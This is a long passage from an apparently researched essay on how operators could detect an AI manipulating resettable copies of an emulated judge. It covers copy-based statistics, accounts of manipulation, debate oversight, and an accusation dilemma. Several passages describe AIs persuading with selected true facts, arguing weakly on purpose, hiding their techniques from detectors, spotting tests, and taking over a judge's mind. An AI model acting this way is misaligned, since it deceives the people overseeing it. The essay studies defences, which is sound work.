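The number of copies depends mostly on how small an influence the operators want to detect. A common standard in experiments is to accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and to demand an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the stated size. That chance is called the power of the test. If p₀ is the approval rate in one arm and p₁ the rate in the other, the number of copies needed in each arm is approximately

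n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 35%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.2275 = 0.3875 and the squared difference is 0.0225, so n is about 135. For a rise from 20% to 21%, the squared difference falls to 0.0001 and n is about 25,600. Detecting an influence one-fifteenth as large therefore takes about 190 times as many copies.

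Separating the effect of the AI's words from the effect of the hour also requires more copies. Distinguishing 35% from the neutral arm's 26% takes about 407 copies per arm, three times as many as distinguishing it from 20%.

To study one hearing with three arms of 25,600 copies each, running every copy for an hour, the operators would have to run nearly nine years of subjective experience. If each reset had a 1% chance of killing a person, the expected number of deaths would be 768. A court that takes that possibility seriously can't simply add more copies to get a more precise measurement.

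With 135 copies per arm, a one-point shift would trigger the alarm only about 5.5% of the time, barely more often than no shift at all. An AI that brought 1,000 such cases would still win about ten extra approvals. The operators could look for a small, steady influence by pooling results from many hearings. About 190 hearings of this size would supply enough copies, provided the AI pushed in the same direction each time.

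### Running pairs with the same random noise

Some of the variation between copies is luck, and the operators may be able to give both arms the same luck. They would run copies in pairs, one exposed and one unexposed, and feed both members of a pair the same random numbers. If Y₁ is the exposed copy's verdict and Y₀ the unexposed copy's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the variance of the difference is

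Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

The covariance measures how much the two verdicts vary together. It is zero if the noise is independent and should be positive if the noise is shared, because noise that makes one copy more likely to approve does the same to its partner. In the best case, whenever the unexposed copy approves, its exposed partner does too, and pairs disagree only when the AI's material tipped the exposed copy towards approval. The number of pairs needed then falls as follows.

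| Share of the greatest possible covariance | Pairs needed, 20% to 35% | Pairs needed, 20% to 21% |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent noise) | 135 | 25,600 |
| 10% | 126 | 23,100 |
| 50% | 90 | 13,200 |
| 90% | 54 | 3,300 |
| 100% | 45 | 780 |

The reduction in the number of pairs needed is proportional to the covariance, and it is greatest for small influences. Perfectly matched noise would cut the number by about 97% for the one-point rise and by about two-thirds for the rise to 35%.

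Language models offer some evidence that this can work. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compared different models on the same questions, using the same random numbers to select each model's words. Sharing the random numbers reduced the number of samples they needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. They also proved that, with a common type of sampling method, sharing always reduces the variance when both models must choose between the same two words. The proof should also apply to a single model that hears two different things and then answers "approve" or "refuse". The case is harder if the model first writes out its reasoning, because once two copies choose different words, each continues from its own text.

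Reusing the same random numbers is also harder than it sounds, because a program normally takes them in order from a long fixed list. If one copy uses a single extra number, every later event in that copy gets a different number from the same event in the other copy. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated epidemic in which some people receive a vaccine that does nothing. The program still draws one number per recipient to check whether the vaccine worked, so later infections and recoveries happen to different people than they would have without the vaccine. The paper's remedy is to calculate each random number from a label for its event, so that the same event gets the same number whatever came before it. In an emulation, the label might name one connection between neurons at one moment. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based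 simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier method for keeping the numbers aligned, using disease models, and in some applications the method cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold.

Sharing random numbers may not help if the judge is an emulated brain. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, saved the state of a simulated piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons, then resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. The team then kept the random numbers fixed and made one neuron fire one extra time. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. The extra firing could have put the two runs out of step in the list of random numbers, as the useless vaccine does, so the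 team repeated the test with connections that used no random numbers. The result was similar, which means the network itself amplifies small differences. An exposed judge and an unexposed one hear different things from the first second, so by the end of an hour, sharing random numbers might no longer make their results any easier to compare, and the operators would again need 135 or 25,600 copies per arm.

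Noise that changes a neuron's voltage may not change a verdict, though. When Nolte and colleagues fed the network signals recorded from a rat's whisker system, its responses became more repeatable, and a few neurons fired at almost the same times in every run. A firm opinion could similarly survive a lot of noise. But then nearly all copies would rule alike even without pairing, so pairing would have little variation to remove. Pairing would help most in borderline cases, where amplified noise probably also does the most damage. The network models a small patch of cortex that doesn't deliberate, so these results can't settle how far this holds for a whole brain.

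The same amplification limits what the operators can learn from a single pair. If two copies with perfectly matched noise always ruled alike after hearing the same thing, one split pair would show that the AI's material could change the verdict. But in a chaotic brain, a cough in the courtroom might also change the verdict, so the operators have to go back to comparing proportions.

### False alarms

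Each comparison carries a 5% risk of a false alarm. If an AI had no influence in any of 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In 100 such comparisons, the operators should expect five false alarms on average. The risk of a false alarm rises quickly if they test several questions, versions of an argument and judges, or if they keep adding copies until a difference appears.

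Hewitt and colleagues tested whether six language models had different effects on people's opinions on each of 12 topics, and got p = 0.01 for one topic. Twelve independent tests would give at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time even if the models had identical effects, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

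The simplest adjustment divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 tests has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. Carro and colleagues used a slightly less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni method. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Any such correction makes real influence harder to detect. With 135 copies per arm and a threshold of 0.25%, the chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% drops from 80% to about 41%. Getting back to 80% would take about 257 copies per arm. This matters a great deal for a safeguard, because missing real influence may do far more harm than a false alarm.

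A resettable judge allows a remedy that needs fewer runs. The operators can test every case at the ordinary 5% level and repeat the experiment, with fresh copies, only for cases with a significant result. A false alarm would have to happen twice in the same case, which has a probability of 0.25%, so the risk of any false alarm across 20 cases is again about 5%. But a real rise from 20% to 35% would pass both rounds 64% of the time, and most cases would not need the second round.

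### Effects outside the measured question

The comparison covers only the judge's answers to the questions the operators ask. After an hour with the AI, a judge might rule on the grid software as before but have become more willing to let AIs run power stations unsupervised. Resetting the judge erases this change, but the change still matters if the operators use the experiment to decide whether the transcript is safe for people to read, or if they want to save an exposed copy as the starting point for later cases.

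Carro and colleagues looked for effects of this kind on human judges. Some of their participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim about the same subject, such as one about another episode in the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose correctly 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the debate may or may not have changed what they thought about the wider subject.

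Operators of an emulated judge could ask about many more subjects, putting each question to a separate group of copies so that answering one doesn't affect the answer to another. But every extra question requires more copies and adds another chance of a false alarm, and the list of questions will never be complete. An AI might make the judge careless about one particular safety clause, and the operators wouldn't notice unless they happened to ask about a plan that contained it.

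The comparison also can't detect influence that reaches every arm. If the AI helped write the case file, or shaped the judge's training before the state was saved, exposed and unexposed copies would have the same bias, and subtracting one approval rate from the other would cancel it. A difference of zero shows only that the hearing added nothing to any bias the judge already had.

Some effects would appear only after the session ends. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, describes the sleeper effect, in which people at first discount a message because it came with a warning, then come to believe the message as they forget the warning. A copy that rules at the end of the hour still remembers its reasons for doubt, so its ruling would not show this effect. In the experiments on moral values, people whom the chatbot had pushed towards stricter standards also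 wanted harsher punishments, but only at the follow-up two weeks later. That result comes from at most 26 people and is one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

Perhaps more often, influence fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the fundraising experiment, researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A verdict given right after the hearing may therefore reflect an influence on the judge that would have faded by the following week.

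To check for either pattern, the operators could let some copies from all three arms run for another day or two weeks before asking them again. Unlike the people in such studies, the copies can't drop out or hear about the case from others. But they would have more time to form plans and attachments before the reset, so the check is hardest to justify for effects that take the longest to appear.

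## Telling manipulation from a good argument

Suppose that two AIs separately argue for the new grid software, each before 100 fresh copies of the same judge. Of the copies that hear neither AI, 20% approve. The first AI proves, in steps any competent engineer could check, that the old software will shut down the whole grid if two particular substations fail together. The second AI builds its case around a terrifying night the judge spent trapped in a lift during a blackout, which it read about in the judge's memoirs. All 100 copies approve in both cases. Comparing exposed with unexposed copies gives an influence of 80 percentage points for each AI, and running more copies would only make the two figures more precise.

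The operators can't assume that true claims persuade better than false ones either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a language model. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. It persuaded 82% of students when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. Across four experiments, arguing for the truth helped only when people were already very confident, but operators will mostly want a hearing when the judge isn't very confident.

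### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from other kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes problems with each. For the operators, it matters which of these accounts they could test by comparing copies.

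*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a version of the first account, on which a manipulator deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Framing may be an example. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Both descriptions give the same information, so operators could show each to half of the copies and attribute any difference in the verdicts to the wording. This test works only when the material can be reworded without changing its content. It is also unclear which influences the account should cover. Guilt trips don't completely bypass deliberation, yet most people would call them manipulative. But if any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, then so do graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs.

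On another account, manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it in similar terms. The philosopher Alan Strudler's version is the easiest to test, because it says that manipulation would fail if the person knew how it worked. Operators could tell some copies beforehand that the AI has built its case around their memory of the blackout. If those copies refuse, the influence depended on concealment. This test would miss nagging and peer pressure, which work in the open. It could also flag a sound argument, because almost any warning about a speaker makes a listener suspicious. To allow for this, the operators could attach equally pointed warnings to arguments they already know are sound.

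According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty, such as a fear out of proportion to the danger. Michael Klenk proposes instead that manipulators disregard whether their methods show people any real reasons. A speaker with this indifference might still happen to say only true things, and listeners would then respond exactly as they would to an honest speaker. Comparing judges cannot detect the indifference, because it is a fact about the speaker.

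Operators could copy the AI instead of the judge. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) describes a form of cross-examination that does this. The operators restart the AI from just before it gave its answer and change the facts so that its stated reason no longer applies. If it still argues for the new grid software when the altered case file shows that the two substations can't fail together, its stated reason was probably not the real one. However, an AI that recognises the altered file as a test could change its answer.

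Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses or lacking transparency, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to find the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. The operators could follow this advice by testing for each objectionable feature separately.

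### Three signs of drift

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses the closely related question of whether a mind that rules differently after learning something new has drifted or responded properly. It gives three reasons to suspect drift, and each suggests a test for manipulation.

The clearest sign of manipulation is a ruling that obviously contradicts values the judge had stated. Before saving the judge, the operators would have it write down its firm commitments, for example never to approve control software that people can't switch off by hand. After the hearing, copies of the judge that haven't met the AI compare the ruling with the list. A manipulative AI can pass this check by seeking approval for a harmful plan that the list doesn't forbid, and no list will cover every such plan. It could also keep a commitment's wording but change its meaning, for example by counting a switch that takes six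 hours to work as an off switch. The check would also wrongly flag a sound argument if the commitment was itself a mistake, perhaps because the manual switch is what makes the grid collapse.

The next sign of manipulation doesn't depend on a written rule. It appears when a less-informed copy is given a short, faithful summary of what the exposed copy now wants, or of how it reasons, and is confident that the exposed copy has broken a rule that neither of them ever wanted broken. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests using limited AI systems to search for summaries that provoke this reaction, or letting less-informed copies question the exposed one at length.

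A thorough search will raise many false alarms. If each faithful summary of a sound ruling had an independent 2% chance of provoking rejection, a search through 100 of them would find at least one such summary 87% of the time. Correct but surprising rulings would suffer most, because a summary conveys the surprising conclusion without much of the reasoning. An eighteenth-century doctor who heard only that later doctors would deliberately infect healthy children with a cattle disease might have concluded that they had gone mad. But a forged safety report could pass easily. The summary would be that the exposed copy approved the software because it did well in trials, and the less-informed copy would see no reason to object.

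The remaining sign is a ruling that depends on the order of the arguments, or on anything else about the process that the copies think shouldn't matter. The operators could split the AI's material into separate points and shuffle them. Five points have 120 possible orders, so 600 copies would allow five for each order. If 80% of copies approve when the blackout story comes first and 15% approve when the cost figures come first, the order has influenced the judge more than it should. A forged figure that persuades wherever it appears would pass this test. A proof would fail because its later steps make no sense before the earlier ones, so the operators should shuffle only points that don't depend on each other. They should also shuffle an honest engineer's presentation for comparison, since order may affect how people respond to honest material too.

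Some material may keep triggering these signs even though no one can tell whether the judge has gone wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* says that a cautious institution could then refuse to engage with the material, settle for a less than ideal option that is safe from catastrophe, and design weak AI systems to recognise and block the material. A court could keep the old grid software on these grounds. But applied widely, this policy would keep every unsettling argument from the judge, including the correct ones. The paper acknowledges that an extreme version would halt progress in philosophy.

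### Giving copies only the facts

Another group of copies could receive a list of the AI's factual claims, without its stories, emphasis or emotional appeals. If 75% of them approve, compared with 80% after the full hearing, those claims explain most of the influence. If approval stays near 20%, something else in the hearing was responsible.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an AI can mislead people with accurate claims. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model told to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. When the model was told to argue in favour and was free to lie, belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When it was also told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points.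 This added instruction sometimes led the model to argue against the theory instead, but when it did argue in favour, the rise was 64% as large as when it was free to lie.

Costello and colleagues attribute what remained to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The model could pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two of them side by side so that they implied something false. A list of such facts would pass the test, since every item is true. To detect this, the operators would need a fuller list from someone who knows what the AI left out. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* describes a similar limit to searching text for manipulative techniques. An AI could turn people against a group by never mentioning anything good about it, and no single sentence would reveal the bias. The paper suggests looking for such bias across many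 of the AI's outputs.

The test can also fail an honest AI whose contribution was to put known facts together. Engineers may have known every fact in the substation proof for years without seeing what followed from them. Copies of the judge that get only the list of facts might miss it too, and the operators would then mistake a good explanation for manipulation. The operators could add the AI's reasoning in neutral language, but someone would have to separate the reasoning from the advocacy, which is close to the problem the test was meant to solve.

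Operators could also let exposed copies hear a fact-check before they rule. In the same experiments, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then talked with a model that rebutted the false claims, and their belief fell below where it had started. In a later study, arguments against the theories kept their effect after corrections. A fact-check should therefore weaken an approval that rests on false claims but not one that rests on sound claims. Paltering would again go undetected, and the operators would need a fact-checker more reliable than the judge.

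### Making the AI argue the other side

The operators could also have the AI argue against the software to a separate group of copies. Each copy would hear only one side, unlike in a debate. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. If an AI can raise or lower the judge's confidence by 30 points depending on its instructions, the hearing mostly measures the AI's skill, and the operators learn little about the software.

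In the first study by Costello and colleagues, a model without its usual safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. Operators who discarded every symmetric influence would have discarded the arguments against these theories too, though nearly all the theories were false. A symmetric result shows that the judge can't tell which side is right after hearing only one, but the argument it heard may still be sound.

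Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour, a difference the averages did not show. Large changes of mind may therefore be somewhat more likely to be towards the truth, and operators could compare the whole spread of responses as well as the average. But this pattern comes from a varied group of people, and copies of one judge might not show it.

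A manipulative AI could pass by arguing weakly for the side it doesn't want to win, so that its preferred conclusion seems better supported. In the last of the four studies, the researchers told four models to promote the theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14. Its refusal happened to favour the truth, but an AI protecting a falsehood could produce the same pattern. The operators could have a different AI argue the other side, though a difference in skill might then look like a difference in the evidence.

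Combining the three signs of drift with these two comparisons would catch more manipulation, but it would also flag more sound arguments. If, for example, each of the five tests caught half of all manipulation and wrongly flagged a tenth of sound arguments, independently of the others, together they would catch 97% of manipulation and flag 41% of sound arguments. The 97% would probably fall once an AI learned about the tests and looked for material that passed all of them, such as well-chosen true facts that persuade in any order, while honest speakers would still face the false alarms. With so many false alarms, it would be better to give flagged cases a slower, more careful hearing than to refuse them.

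### Predicting what a message will do

A defender might also try to predict a message's effect before the judge hears it. The computer engineer Wei Dai and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed this idea online, imagining a future in which AI assistants read people's incoming messages first. Dai asked how an assistant could tell a sincere conversation about morality from one in which someone's AI had planned every remark to convert the listener to an ideology. Dai considered a filter that learns what each person would naturally say and flags anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and with such a filter, moral progress would depend on what the filter predicted people would say.

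Christiano preferred to look at what a message does to the listener. An attacker who chooses a message for its manipulative effect has to predict that effect, so a defender who is just as capable can predict it too, and can warn the listener or discount the result. Christiano made this more precise with three quantities:

- X is the judgement that the person would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement that they actually reach.
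- X″ is the defender's best estimate of X after seeing X′.

If the defender knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way a speech will move the defender's estimate. Suppose the defender foresees that a speech will raise the judge's confidence that the grid software is safe from 40 to 70, whether or not it is safe. The defender then learns nothing from a report of 70 and leaves its own estimate unchanged. If the speech would instead produce 70 for safe software and 50 for unsafe software, a report of 70 is evidence that the software is safe. Operators could measure these effects by trying similar speeches on fresh copies of a resettable judge, in staged cases with known answers.

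Christiano acknowledged that nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and that other people may know relevant things that the defender doesn't. Dai was most worried about attacks that resemble ordinary philosophical conversation. These might rely on a false step that neither the listener nor the assistant could detect, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

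Christiano then described a simple version of such an attack. The attacker thinks of several things a person might naturally say and sends the one that moves the listener furthest towards the attacker's conclusion. Any of these messages could come up in an honest conversation, but the effects of the choices add up over time. A capable defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but it doesn't see the ones the attacker rejected. It therefore can't tell whether the attacker picked an unusually persuasive message or whether honest discussion would lead to the same conclusion.

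Christiano expected the defender to notice after a few messages that the errors kept pushing in the same direction. He thought the problem arises only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender and its AI do not, or when the defender has some other reason to defer to those people. A judge who is less capable than the AI will often be in a similar position.

### Using copies to detect selection

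The operators could use copies of the emulated judges to measure how much natural messages about the case change the judges' confidence. They would collect 100 messages written to explain the case without aiming at either verdict, give each one to its own group of fresh judges, and record the group's average change in confidence. They could then compare these results with the change the AI's message produces.

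Suppose the effects of natural messages are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5. An attacker who draws several of these messages and sends the most persuasive one can expect the following results.

| Messages to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 9.7 points |
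| 100 | 2.5 | 14.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 18.2 points |

The attacker gains less and less from a wider search. Searching 1,000 messages instead of 100 adds less than four points and makes the choice easier to detect, since only about one natural message in 1,700 would be as persuasive as the expected best of 1,000. A single best-of-ten message is much harder to notice, because about 6% of natural messages would be as persuasive. But if ten messages in a row averaged 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the result would be nearly five standard errors above what the operators should expect, which would almost never happen by chance. Christiano predicted this build-up of evidence, but the operators would have to keep the tally themselves.

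The measurement would take many copies. If confidence varies between copies with a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating one message's average effect with a standard error of 2 points takes 100 copies. Testing 100 natural messages would therefore take 10,000 hearings.

It is also unclear who should write the natural messages. If the AI under suspicion writes them, it can make them persuasive too, so its real message doesn't stand out. If human experts or a weaker AI write them, an argument that only the stronger AI could have found will look suspicious because it is better. The bell curve assumption may also fail, since one brilliant proof could be far more persuasive than anything in the sample.

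Even with perfect measurement, a serious objection would remain, because honest advocates also choose their strongest arguments. A good lawyer may think of 100 arguments and open with the best. Suppose that a message's persuasiveness is the sum of its soundness and its trickery, which are independent and have equal variance. An honest advocate who picks the soundest of 100 messages will, on average, send one that is 1.8 standard deviations more persuasive than the mean. A manipulator who picks the most persuasive of 16 will, on average, match that, but half of the advantage will come from trickery. The measurement can show that both probably chose carefully, but not whether they chose for soundness or for persuasiveness.

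The operators could require the AI to hand over its rejected drafts and explain its choice. But they couldn't be sure it had handed over all of them, and someone would still have to read them to decide whether it had picked the soundest one.

### Who checks the argument?

Anyone who reads an argument closely enough to judge it is exposed to any manipulation it contains. If a checker concludes the reasoning is sound, the argument may have fooled the checker in the same way as the judge, and adding another checker only repeats the problem. A checker who reads only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

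*AGI and Lock-in* answers this objection with a rule that everyone is reset if even a few testers are suspicious. An argument can therefore fool most testers and still be caught. Suppose 100 independent testers each have a 5% chance of seeing through a manipulation. At least one will do so 99.4% of the time. But if each tester also has a 1% chance of objecting to a sound argument, 63% of sound arguments will cause an alarm. Requiring at least three objections reduces false alarms to 8% of sound arguments and still catches 88% of manipulations.

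Copies of one person share weaknesses, so they are not independent in this way. If one manipulation in ten exploits such a weakness, no number of copies will catch more than 90%. Emulations of different people would be better, and research on persuasion offers some help in choosing them. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a questionnaire, were best at resisting persuasion. Costello and colleagues estimated that hearing the case for a conspiracy theory rather than the case against it made a difference of 39 points in belief for the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least easily moved quarter. But people who trusted AI less were harder to move in either direction, so a panel of stubborn testers might resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

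An alarm also doesn't show which testers the AI has manipulated. If the AI wants the court to refuse a good plan, the objectors may be the ones it has fooled. After the reset, the same material could set off the same alarm with a new panel. A count of objections alone wouldn't show what was wrong, but a record of the reasons would expose its readers to part of the argument. If a few testers always reject a sound proof out of prejudice, the rule would block that proof every time.

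*AGI and Lock-in* also suggests ways to check a mind without taking in everything that influenced it. Supervisors could monitor selected parts of its activity for signs that its goals have changed. With an emulated person, software might learn to recognise strong emotions or lying, and could report that the judge was terrified when it approved the plan. That report would be useful, but terror may be reasonable if the grid is about to fail. The paper also suggests having many checkers each analyse a small part of the mind. Operators could divide an argument in the same way. This would work for a proof whose steps can be checked one at a time, but it would miss paltering, which uses true statements that mislead in combination.

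Another option is to have narrow AI systems read the arguments. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* proposes that one AI try to persuade people of statements the researchers know to be true or false, and that another look for the techniques it uses. The researchers would then train narrow detectors to flag those techniques. The paper warns that experiments with human participants could take a long time. Resettable judges could shorten them, because thousands of copies could hear different arguments at once, but this would mean deliberately manipulating copies of a person.

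A detector might find that a technique is three times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones. If 10% of an AI's claims are false, finding the technique in one of its arguments raises the chance that the claim is false to 25%. This is useful evidence, but the claim is still probably true. The AI could also invent a trick that works only in one unusual case, or hold back its best techniques during the experiments so that the detectors never learn them. By the plan's estimate, this approach might help people supervise AIs trained with 100 times as much effective computing power as those they could supervise without it, but it probably would not work on a superintelligent AI.

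## Running a debate with resets

When an AI makes an argument, a second AI of equal ability may find flaws that a human checker would miss. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) bases an oversight method on this idea. Two AIs, each trained to win, argue before a judge who is weaker than either of them. The game has four steps.

1. Both AIs see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
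2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One AI's win counts as the other's loss, so neither gains by helping its opponent.

Suppose someone asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, and doesn't need a list of everything that matters about the two places. The debate follows a single line of argument and ends when one AI can't add anything it expects to change the judge's mind.

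Irving and colleagues designed the game mainly for training, so that an AI that had learned to win honestly could later answer questions without a debate. A court deciding whether to install new grid software would instead run the debate on the case itself. Either way, the method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, since it may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

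"AI safety via debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a whole image and argued for different digits by revealing six of its pixels, three each, to a judge that saw nothing else. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one program argued for the right digit and the other had to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit and could win with any wrong digit.

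The judge in this test was a fixed program that started every game in the same state, much as a reset judge would. Before each move, the players tried 10,000 continuations on it. Most of the lies that still worked exploited a few of the judge's confusions, such as mistaking a 5 for an 8.

### How much a weak judge can decide

In theory, a debate can settle questions that are too large for the judge to work through. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to a million, and how many of them lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that the parts add up in each round and that Alice is right about whether the last number is prime.

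To find out how far this method goes, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a program H. It reads the question q and the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With perfect play on both sides, Alice wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

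In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on until H rules for her. On its own, H can decide only the questions in a class called P. If one AI proposes solutions for H to check, H can decide the questions in NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two opposed AIs and a polynomial number of rounds, H can decide the questions in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

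Irving and colleagues call this theorem an analogy. It guarantees only that a suitable H exists for each problem in PSPACE, and a particular person may not be a suitable H. The H in the theorem is a program that applies its rule correctly to every transcript and never gets tired or starts to favor Alice. The theorem also assumes that both AIs play perfectly. If some sequence of words makes a human judge side with whoever says it, a perfect player says those words first.

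### The takeover accusation

Irving and colleagues considered an AI that takes over the judge's mind through text. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so keeping statements short would give the other AI a chance to expose the attempt and win. They acknowledged that this defense doesn't cover an AI whose first successful takeover frees it from control.

In an online discussion, Wei Dai pointed out a problem with this defence. Suppose Bob is arguing for the new grid software and Alice, his opponent, is about to lose. She tells the judge that Bob is taking over the judge's mind and that the judge must not read anything more from him. If she is right, reading Bob's reply could complete the takeover. If she is lying, refusing to read it lets her win. The judge could ask her to explain how the attack works, but she might include her own attack in the explanation.

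One participant suggested that the judge stop reading Bob and give Alice a 25% chance of winning. Dai replied that Bob would then win 75% of the time even after Alice had exposed a real attack. Choosing a different number doesn't solve this. If the accuser wins with probability *c*, a debater who was certain to lose gains *c* by making a false accusation, and an attacker keeps a 1 − *c* chance of winning after being caught, so reducing one increases the other.

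The other participant then suggested making Alice refute Bob's statements rather than demand silence. Dai compared a vulnerable judge to a computer with a bug in its network software that lets the wrong input take control of the machine. If such a judge keeps reading Bob's messages, nothing Alice says will help. The suggestion therefore works only if judges have no such weaknesses, and Dai could not find an argument for that in the original paper.

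### Forking the judge at the accusation

The discussion mentions a "retrograde amnesia chamber", which would make a human operator forget the session. Amnesia would limit the lasting harm to the operator, but it wouldn't show how the operator would have ruled without hearing Bob's reply. Operators could learn this about an emulated judge by forking it, which means running copies from the same saved state through different versions of the debate.

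- *Stopped copies* hear the debate up to and including the accusation, and then rule.
- *Bob-only copies* hear Bob's case and nothing from Alice. Bob gives it as one speech, since replies make little sense without the objections they answer.
- *Full copies* hear everything, including Bob's reply to the accusation and Alice's response.

Each copy returns only "approve" or "refuse" before its reset. Suppose 20% of copies that hear neither AI would approve the software. The table shows five invented results.

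| Stopped copies approving | Bob-only copies approving | Full copies approving | What the operators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | The accusation hardly matters |
| 30% | 90% | 30% | Bob persuades only when nobody answers |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | Bob's reply overcame the accusation, by evidence or by attack |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | Alice's words decided the case, by evidence or by attack |
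| 90% | 90% | 90% | Bob had won before the accusation, by evidence or by attack |

If all three groups rule about the same way as unexposed copies, the operators can use the verdict without finding out whether the accusation was true. If Bob persuades only the copies that never hear Alice, then Bob's reply didn't overcome her objections, and the judge ends up close to its original view. This doesn't prove that Bob attacked the judge, because many honest speeches persuade people until somebody answers them.

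If approval jumps from 30% to 90% after Bob's reply, the operators face Dai's dilemma again. Either an honest AI answering a false accusation well or an attacker completing its manipulation would produce this jump. But the operators now know that approval depends on the reply, and they can investigate the reply without listening to it themselves. For example, they could have a different AI that has never interacted with this judge answer the accusation on Bob's behalf. If 85% of the judge's copies still approve, Bob's reply probably relied on something other advocates can find too, such as evidence. If only 35% approve, Bob's particular wording or skill mattered, which is suspicious but would also happen if Bob were just an unusually good engineer.

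The operators also need to know how the judge reacts to accusations in general. They could stage debates between AIs told to be honest and insert Alice's accusation into half of them. If the accusation lowers approval from 60% to 30% even in these debates, a similar drop in the real case is weak evidence against Bob. Large differences can be detected with few copies. By the earlier formula for comparing groups, telling 30% from 90% takes about seven copies per group, though the formula is rough for groups this small.

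Forking can't expose an attack that succeeded in Bob's opening statement, because all three groups hear it. When every group approves at 90%, only a comparison with the unexposed copies shows that the judges' views have changed, and it can't show whether an attack changed them.

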